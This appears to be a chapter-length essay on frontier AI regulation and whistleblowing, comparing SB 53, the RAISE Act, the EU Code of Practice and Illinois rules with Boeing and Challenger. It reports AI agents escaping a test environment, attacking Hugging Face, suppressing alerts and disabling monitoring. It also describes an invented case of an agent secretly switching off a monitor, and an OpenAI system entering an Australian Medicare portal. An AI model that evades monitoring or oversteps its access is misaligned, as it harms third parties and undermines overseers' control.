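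However, the company still writes the rules and can loosen them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, which dropped its commitment to pause, needs an explanation but does not need anyone's approval. A developer also takes less legal risk by making vague promises, because they are harder to break.

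Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on how its own safety framework is worded. In the law's second month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company was treating as High capability for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

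#### Deadlines force someone to classify an event

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Someone at the company therefore has to decide quickly whether an unusual event counts.

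Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. But a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The seven runs in the invented example might qualify because the agent switched off a monitor and did not mention it, but the company could argue that the test was designed to provoke this or that the risk was small.

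New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. New York's period also starts earlier. In the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. If a launch were a week away, a 72-hour deadline would force a decision before the release, while a 15-day deadline could expire after it.

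#### Naming an owner

A law can also require a company to decide who is responsible for a risk. The clearest example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

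That chapter requires signatories to assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the risk management works. A company might give these to a board committee, its executives, a chief risk officer and its internal auditors, respectively. This resembles the three lines model, with a board committee on top. After an accident, an official can ask which executive owned the risk, which makes it harder for the company to spread the blame across many people who each did a small part.

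The Code also describes signs of a healthy risk culture, including leaders who communicate the importance of safety, staff who can challenge decisions, and pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking. A regulator can easily check whether a company surveyed its staff about its risk culture, but will find it harder to judge whether they answered honestly.

The American laws do less to make a specific person responsible for safety decisions. New York requires a company to name three contacts for official inquiries, but they may have no power over releases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, comes closer by requiring an outside auditor to assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for its framework. An auditor could therefore report that a senior safety officer has no authority.

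None of these laws requires an executive to certify personally that a model is safe enough. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
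| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and yearly audits from 2028 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
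| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
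| **Power over an unsafe model** | None in this law | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None in this law | None in this law |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held cash and short-term investments worth 132,000 times California's maximum fine. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion, large enough that the board would discuss it.

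### What legislators took out

The American laws were stricter in their early drafts. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that SB 53's supporters made to reduce opposition, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another California Legislature analysis says amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

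New York also weakened its bill. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

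Some of these changes have respectable reasons behind them. A small company may not be able to afford a compliance department, and "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply to a technology that nobody fully understands. It is harder to defend counting mainly harm that has already happened. A similar rule at NASA would not have required anyone to report the O-ring damage on flights before the Challenger disaster, because that damage hurt nobody.

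Illinois restored the audit requirement, which Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes as the first in the United States. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that complying with equivalent federal rules could satisfy the state's requirements if Illinois designates those rules.

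### California sues OpenAI

The largest enforcement action against a frontier developer over its internal testing relies at least partly on much older law. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

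CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment before the attack, which he described as one of 80 known incidents. In a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability.

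A prosecutor might understandably want more than SB 53 provides. The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion of damage, so it would count as a critical safety incident under the law only if it met the test for deceiving the developer. The EU's Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days even if no one is hurt.

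The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The order could matter more than the money because it would give a judge influence over how OpenAI tests its models.

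OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports about the incident. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI has a point about incentives, because if a company's disclosures become evidence against it, its lawyers will want it to disclose less next time. But a company should not gain immunity for dangerous conduct by disclosing it. A court could address both concerns by imposing a smaller penalty when a company discloses promptly.

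Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on this point, every developer will have reason to check its safety promises before publishing them, including those that no AI law requires. Developers could respond by making more honest promises or by promising less.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Another incident shows how long OpenAI took to warn a directly affected government. In June 2026, an OpenAI system got into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The public admission came in October.

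The government therefore learned of the access more than two months after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. A company has some reasons to wait, since it may have to search a huge number of agent logs to find out what happened, and a mistaken warning about a national health system could cause needless alarm. But the people who run the portal cannot start checking their own records and closing any gap until they know about the access. The Canadian police were in a similar position before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

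The American laws would probably not have set a deadline in this case. Access to a portal is not a critical safety incident unless it involves serious harm or the kind of deception described above. Even if this had counted as one, the developer would normally have had to report it under SB 53 only to an office in California, with no duty to tell Australia. Australian privacy law generally gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, but this duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, so it puts little pressure on a developer whose system gets into somebody else's computers to act quickly.

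A better rule would require developers to warn the owner of an affected system within a few days of having good reason to suspect unauthorised access, even before they know the cause. They could correct the details later, as the American laws allow for incident reports.

### When governments want fewer restrictions

In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

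*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the litigation that followed. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. When Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, the company's latest reported step was asking the full court to rehear the case.

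The government has a serious argument. Voters choose the people who run the armed forces, and nobody elected a private company to decide which lawful operations may use its technology. But a developer knows the weaknesses of its own models. If it thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets, refusing to supply it for that purpose is a safety decision like any other. The government could have bought from another company without declaring this one a security risk.

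The dispute also shows that a customer can impose a much harsher sanction than a regulator. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, while the designation threatened Anthropic's business with the federal government and with others who feared losing federal work. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Executives at other developers can see what happened to Anthropic after it refused, so the designation may influence their decisions even if Anthropic wins.

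California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws more broadly. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes the tension between New York's law and the administration's efforts to replace state rules with a single federal one. Until a federal law passes, the promise of one does not restrain anyone, though developers might reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty.

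State governments also have reasons to want fast growth. The L.A. Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The investment did not stop Bonta from suing one of those two companies, but it could affect which laws legislators are willing to pass, particularly if a company threatens to leave.

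#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

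The accord's provisions for an outside auditor and a board committee would address several weaknesses in the companies' published frameworks. The accord also covers Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code. A company may find it embarrassing to cancel an audit it has promised the president.

But the accord is weak by Bovens's definition of accountability. The president can demand an explanation, but he set no penalty for a bad one, and he wants the industry to move quickly. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A developer would have less to fear from him for releasing a model too early than for refusing a military contract.

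The accord could still gain legal force indirectly. If a company falsely advertises that it follows the accord, a state attorney general could call this deceptive, much as Bonta has done with OpenAI's promises. Voluntary standards can also affect a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. The court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A future court could similarly ask why a developer skipped a cheap audit that its industry had publicly endorsed.

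### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Governments with much stronger powers than these have still failed to stop a dangerous product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about a year and a half before the first of its two crashes.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll could approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

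Delegation can work well, because the engineers who designed a system usually understand it best. But it depends on them telling the regulator when something is wrong, even if this delays their employer's product. The MAX had new software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency.

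Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and a prominent new system would have made such training more likely.

Surveys provide direct evidence that delegated employees felt pressure. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a congressional committee published during its investigation of the crashes, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA surveyed a small sample of Boeing's delegated employees in 2021, after the crashes, and 35 per cent reported pressure or other obstacles to their independence.

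These surveys measure what employees perceived and don't show that anyone approved an unsafe part because of it. The two percentages can't show a trend either, because the samples and questions differed. But a system that depends on employees to raise problems is unreliable if more than a quarter of them are afraid to do so.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses for this work and allowed penalties for interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

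### Do AI regulators depend on developers in the same way?

AI regulators depend on developers for knowledge at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing. Aviation has well-established tests developed over decades, and an engineer who leaves Boeing can apply them at the FAA. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are new and often disputed, and many of the people who understand them work for the developers, which can pay far more than a government can.

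Under California's SB 53, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office, which also prepares the state for wildfires and earthquakes, has no power under the law to run its own tests. New York is setting up a specialist office inside its financial regulator and charging developers to fund it, which should help with staffing. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it too needs people who can judge the results.

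The FAA had more direct legal power over Boeing than an American state has over an AI developer. When it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated parts of the checking to Boeing but kept the final decision, so it could have taken those parts back. It could also ground the aircraft, and did so after the second crash. A state that receives an alarming report about an AI model has no certificate to withdraw, so it would have to persuade a court to act under some other law.

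AI developers also have no equivalent of Boeing's delegated employees. A safety researcher who tests a model works only for the company and owes the regulator nothing beyond what ordinary law requires. This avoids the divided loyalty that caused trouble at Boeing, but only because nobody inside the company represents the public. Some developers have promised embedded evaluators, who could fill part of this gap if they can report what they find.

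Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation software as a model for AI because its standards require documents that trace each stage of development, which lets authorities audit it. They also argue that these requirements have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of this approach. Its flight-control software, MCAS, did more or less what its specification required, but the specification was wrong, and so was the assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds. An auditor who only compared the software with its specification could have approved it.

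AI regulators could copy the Boeing survey more easily than the rest of aviation's system. They could anonymously survey safety staff at every large developer about whether they had felt pressure to change a finding and whether they feared reporting that pressure. The survey would cost little and reveal no technical secrets, and publishing the results each year could show which companies were getting worse.

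### Defensive paperwork or leverage for objectors?

A common objection to laws like SB 53 is that they produce documents written mainly to protect the company. Critics say that staff learn to avoid phrases that would look bad in court, lawyers edit the risk assessment, and the safety team spends its time on forms. Something similar happened in the invented example, when the lawyers suggested a phone call instead of an email.

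Some evidence supports this worry. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Juraku and Sugawara that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though procedures were formally in order. Bonta's use of OpenAI's disclosures could also make developers less willing to write freely.

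A legal duty can help an employee who wants to object to a release. A tester who says only that she is uneasy can easily lose an argument with an executive who has promised customers a launch date. If she can say that the release would violate the company's framework and that the attorney general could sue, the executive has to consult a lawyer too. She then has to show only that the company has not done what it said it would do, rather than prove that the model is dangerous. Laws that protect whistleblowers make the threat more credible, because the executive knows she could take her evidence outside the company.

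The night before the Challenger launch is a small test of this argument. A written rule required Mulloy and Reinartz to tell Aldrich about the rough seas, but no rule required them to mention the O-rings. They followed the written rule even though it was late and everyone hoped to launch. Following it also let them feel they had done their duty without telling Aldrich about the more serious problem.

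Legal duties therefore give objectors leverage, but mostly on points written down in advance. This makes SB 53's tolerance of vague frameworks a bigger weakness than its small fines, since a tester cannot easily hold her superiors to a phrase like "may consider". It would help to require developers to record who objected to a release, what they said and why the decision-maker disagreed. Kierans and colleagues similarly propose documenting how companies trade off risks and why. Lawyers would still try to tone down such a record, so the law should punish a missing or altered objection more heavily than a decision that was reasonable at the time but turned out badly.

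## How employees raise concerns and what happens to them

A safety rule helps a tester only if she decides to invoke it. An unhappy member of an organisation can leave, or she can stay and try to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps her from leaving at the first disappointment. It often encourages voice, because she still hopes to improve the organisation, but it can also keep her quiet if she comes to see objecting as a betrayal.

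Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics just when it needs them. He also saw that leaving doesn't protect people from some kinds of harm. If a researcher thinks her employer's models endanger everyone, resigning doesn't remove her from that danger. She may stay longer than she would in another job because she fears the company would get worse without her, or she may leave and campaign against it.

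Many employees with concerns stay in their jobs and say nothing. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study of organisational silence, and 85 per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They worried most about being seen as troublemakers, and many thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to show how common silence is, but a ban on dismissing people who speak up addresses neither of these reasons.

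Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being humiliated or punished. In a study of hospital wards in the 1990s, she expected the best-led nursing teams to make the fewest medication errors, but they had the highest recorded rates. Her explanation was that nurses on those wards were more willing to report errors. Engineers working on the space shuttle Columbia said nothing when Linda Ham asked for comments, even though they had permission to speak. If an AI developer receives no complaints through its reporting line, the company may be safe, or its employees may be afraid to complain.

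### When is it worth speaking?

A simple condition summarizes much of this research. An employee will tend to speak up if *p × B > C*, where *p* is the chance that speaking up will change the decision, *B* is how much she values that change, and *C* is how much she expects to lose by speaking up.

Suppose the tester in the invented example would give up $200,000 to have the seven strange runs investigated before the launch. She thinks her objection has a 5 per cent chance of achieving this, so speaking up is worth $10,000 to her. She also thinks it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing her job and unvested shares, worth $300,000, which is an expected loss of $30,000. Whatever happens, she would also face annoyed colleagues, a slower promotion and several unpleasant meetings, which together would be as bad for her as losing another $15,000.

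| | Chance of being heard | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As things stand** | 5% | $10,000 | $45,000 | No |
| **Perfect protection from dismissal** | 5% | $10,000 | $15,000 | No |
| **Managers listen more often** | 10% | $20,000 | $45,000 | No |
| **Both changes** | 10% | $20,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

Even if the employee were fully protected from dismissal, she would need a 7.5 per cent chance of success for speaking up to be worthwhile, compared with 22.5 per cent without that protection. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why a company can sincerely ban retaliation and still hear few concerns.

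People are less calculating than this condition assumes. Some will object out of duty even when they expect to lose, because they value having tried. The condition also leaves out colleagues, who can make silence more likely. If a dozen people know about the seven runs, each may reasonably hope that someone more senior or with fewer shares at stake will speak first.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

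AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so employees who speak out can lose a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He mentioned his refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and six days later the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

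Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements put people's shares at risk, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

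If OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Its secrecy clause also hid the problem from people who might have objected, since those who had signed could not warn those who were about to.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee.

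OpenAI has conceded less on the last request. Its current reporting policy, announced in OpenAI (2026), still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The company has a reasonable argument, because publishing details of a model's weaknesses may help people who would misuse it. But an employee who can't share any details is unlikely to convince outsiders.

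In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. Grassley (2024), a letter to Altman from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, took up the complaint in August. The SEC has not announced any action. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had similar clauses, and a co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

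### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee can usually choose between five channels, and the ones with the most power over a launch are often the hardest to use.

| Channel | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Understands the work and can act the same day | May be the person who wants to launch |
| Anonymous line | Hides the employee's name | In a small team, the details may reveal who wrote the report |
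| Board | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets seldom and relies on executives for information |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and impose penalties | May lack the expertise to judge the concern or the power to stop a release |
| Press | Reaches all the other forums at once | Offers the employee the least legal protection |

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, staff can raise concerns with a manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". They can also go to a government authority without telling the company first. The policy prohibits retaliation, including subtle kinds such as deliberately isolating someone, and treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct.

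OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns investigators to credible allegations and normally provides an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and states that their review is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts to check whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with sufficient information. If not, it can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

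This would help when information is filtered out before it reaches the person making the decision. If a similar office at NASA had been asked, the night before the Challenger launch, whether Aldrich knew about the O-rings, it would have found that he did not. It would have helped Boisjoly in Utah less, because the managers who overruled him had just looked at his photographs. In the invented example, Compliance could establish that the chief executive knew about the seven runs, conclude that he was entitled to decide, and close the case.

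This makes some sense, because researchers often disagree about risk and a compliance officer cannot settle whether 3.5 per cent is too much. But the two kinds of report can be hard to tell apart. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, while an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies is misconduct. An employee who sees a skipped test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, even though intent affects whether investigators look into it.

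AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's and finds that it significantly or partly addresses eight of 13 earlier recommendations. AIWI also found no right of appeal, no direct route to the safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. OpenAI may have some of these safeguards in practice, but an employee who is nervous about raising a concern can rely only on the written policy.

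OpenAI can also change the document. The October 2024 version, OpenAI (2024), forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI instead assures anonymous users that it cannot access the data that would identify them. A technical barrier is better than a ban if it works, but it doesn't stop a manager from guessing who raised a concern.

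Other developers publish less. AIWI reports that Anthropic's public policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to internal policies. An Anthropic employee can use the public policy to report a missed Risk Report, but must consult an unpublished document to learn how the company handles a false statement to a customer. Google told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies deal with whistleblowing. In January 2026, AIWI found no published whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

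### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, particularly in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. California's SB 53 gives employees a legal right to raise concerns, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

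A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague who has the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The tester in the invented example would struggle to show such a danger from seven unexplained runs, so a vague framework weakens both her argument and her legal protection.

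SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. These duties are useful because they could improve employees' chances of being heard as well as reduce the risk of speaking up. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly briefings. If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that her report contributed to her punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

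Unlike California's SB 53, European law sometimes protects people who talk to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in many fields, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. OpenAI's policy summarises the conditions for going public in an appendix for European staff. They may be protected if they reported a problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or if they reasonably expect that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or that evidence would disappear.

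American federal law has a larger gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty v. Somers that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial reform law, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who first tells her manager, as most companies ask, can lose her job before those rules protect her. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers in good faith, override secrecy agreements that prevent such reports, let employees take retaliation claims to federal court, and offer double back pay. Congress had not passed it by early 2026.

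### What happens to people who speak

The best data on how people report concerns come from outside AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties. In 2017 it reported that almost 83 per cent of award recipients who had worked for the company concerned had first raised the problem internally. This contradicts the idea that whistleblowers typically go straight to the authorities for money. But the figure covers only people whose tips led to successful cases, so it leaves out those whose manager fixed the problem and those who gave up.

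AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if nine in ten people report internally, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if every channel were equally risky.

The evidence for AI is much thinner. AIWI's *Case Studies* looked at more than 70 cases and has published six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones. Of the six, only Kokotajlo's is mainly about a frontier developer's handling of advanced AI. The others concern Google's ethics research and its censored search engine for China, Facebook's algorithms, Tesla's driver assistance and Microsoft's image generator. In four of them, the person complained internally before going outside the company.

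All six cases on AIWI's list had some effect on the company, but the list may leave out less successful warnings, because one that achieved nothing and never reached a newspaper would be hard for AIWI to find. AIWI also relied on public information and the whistleblowers' own comments, and did not ask the companies for their side.

Outcomes for the six people varied widely. Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, and three of the six founded organisations. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reported in 2026 that he was still unemployed.

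All 16 anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. These numbers are not a basis for ranking the companies, because reporters cover famous firms more closely and braver staff will leak more. AIWI also describes reports that OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out who might have leaked to the press. A company may legitimately protect its secrets this way, but employees with a safety concern will notice that the company can trace leaks.

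### The warnings about OpenAI's security

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026), also carried by NDTV, cites five people familiar with the matter who said employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

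They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could look at projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its most sensitive work separate under strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain the models themselves, and that it now reviews its tools regularly.

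In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages. OpenAI later dismissed him. According to Newser's summary of the 2024 press reports, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to the security concerns he had raised. Aschenbrenner has said publicly that the memo was a major reason. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but his colleagues could have concluded without knowing that writing to the board was risky.

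OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, under an executive named Thibault Sottiaux, according to one person familiar with the change. By then, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and researchers at the security firm Hacktron had broken into employees' accounts and reached the shared repository. The Hacktron break-in supports the employees' complaint. The October arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room is weaker evidence, because better control of code would not have stopped someone from hiding one. However, prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

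These warnings had reached the board, so middle managers had not filtered them out, but for years the employees could not tell whether the warnings had changed anything. A more specific warning seems to have fared no better. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during tests. In the full report, republished by DT Next, the employees said executives had added no security measures and had answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously.

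These accounts come mainly from people who lost the argument, and executives may have rejected other warnings for good reasons. If tighter security limits engineers to seeing only their own project, fewer of them will notice safety problems in other projects. A developer that restricts access to its code should therefore decide who outside each project can still read that project's test results.

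### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. The post had over 115 million views by the next day.

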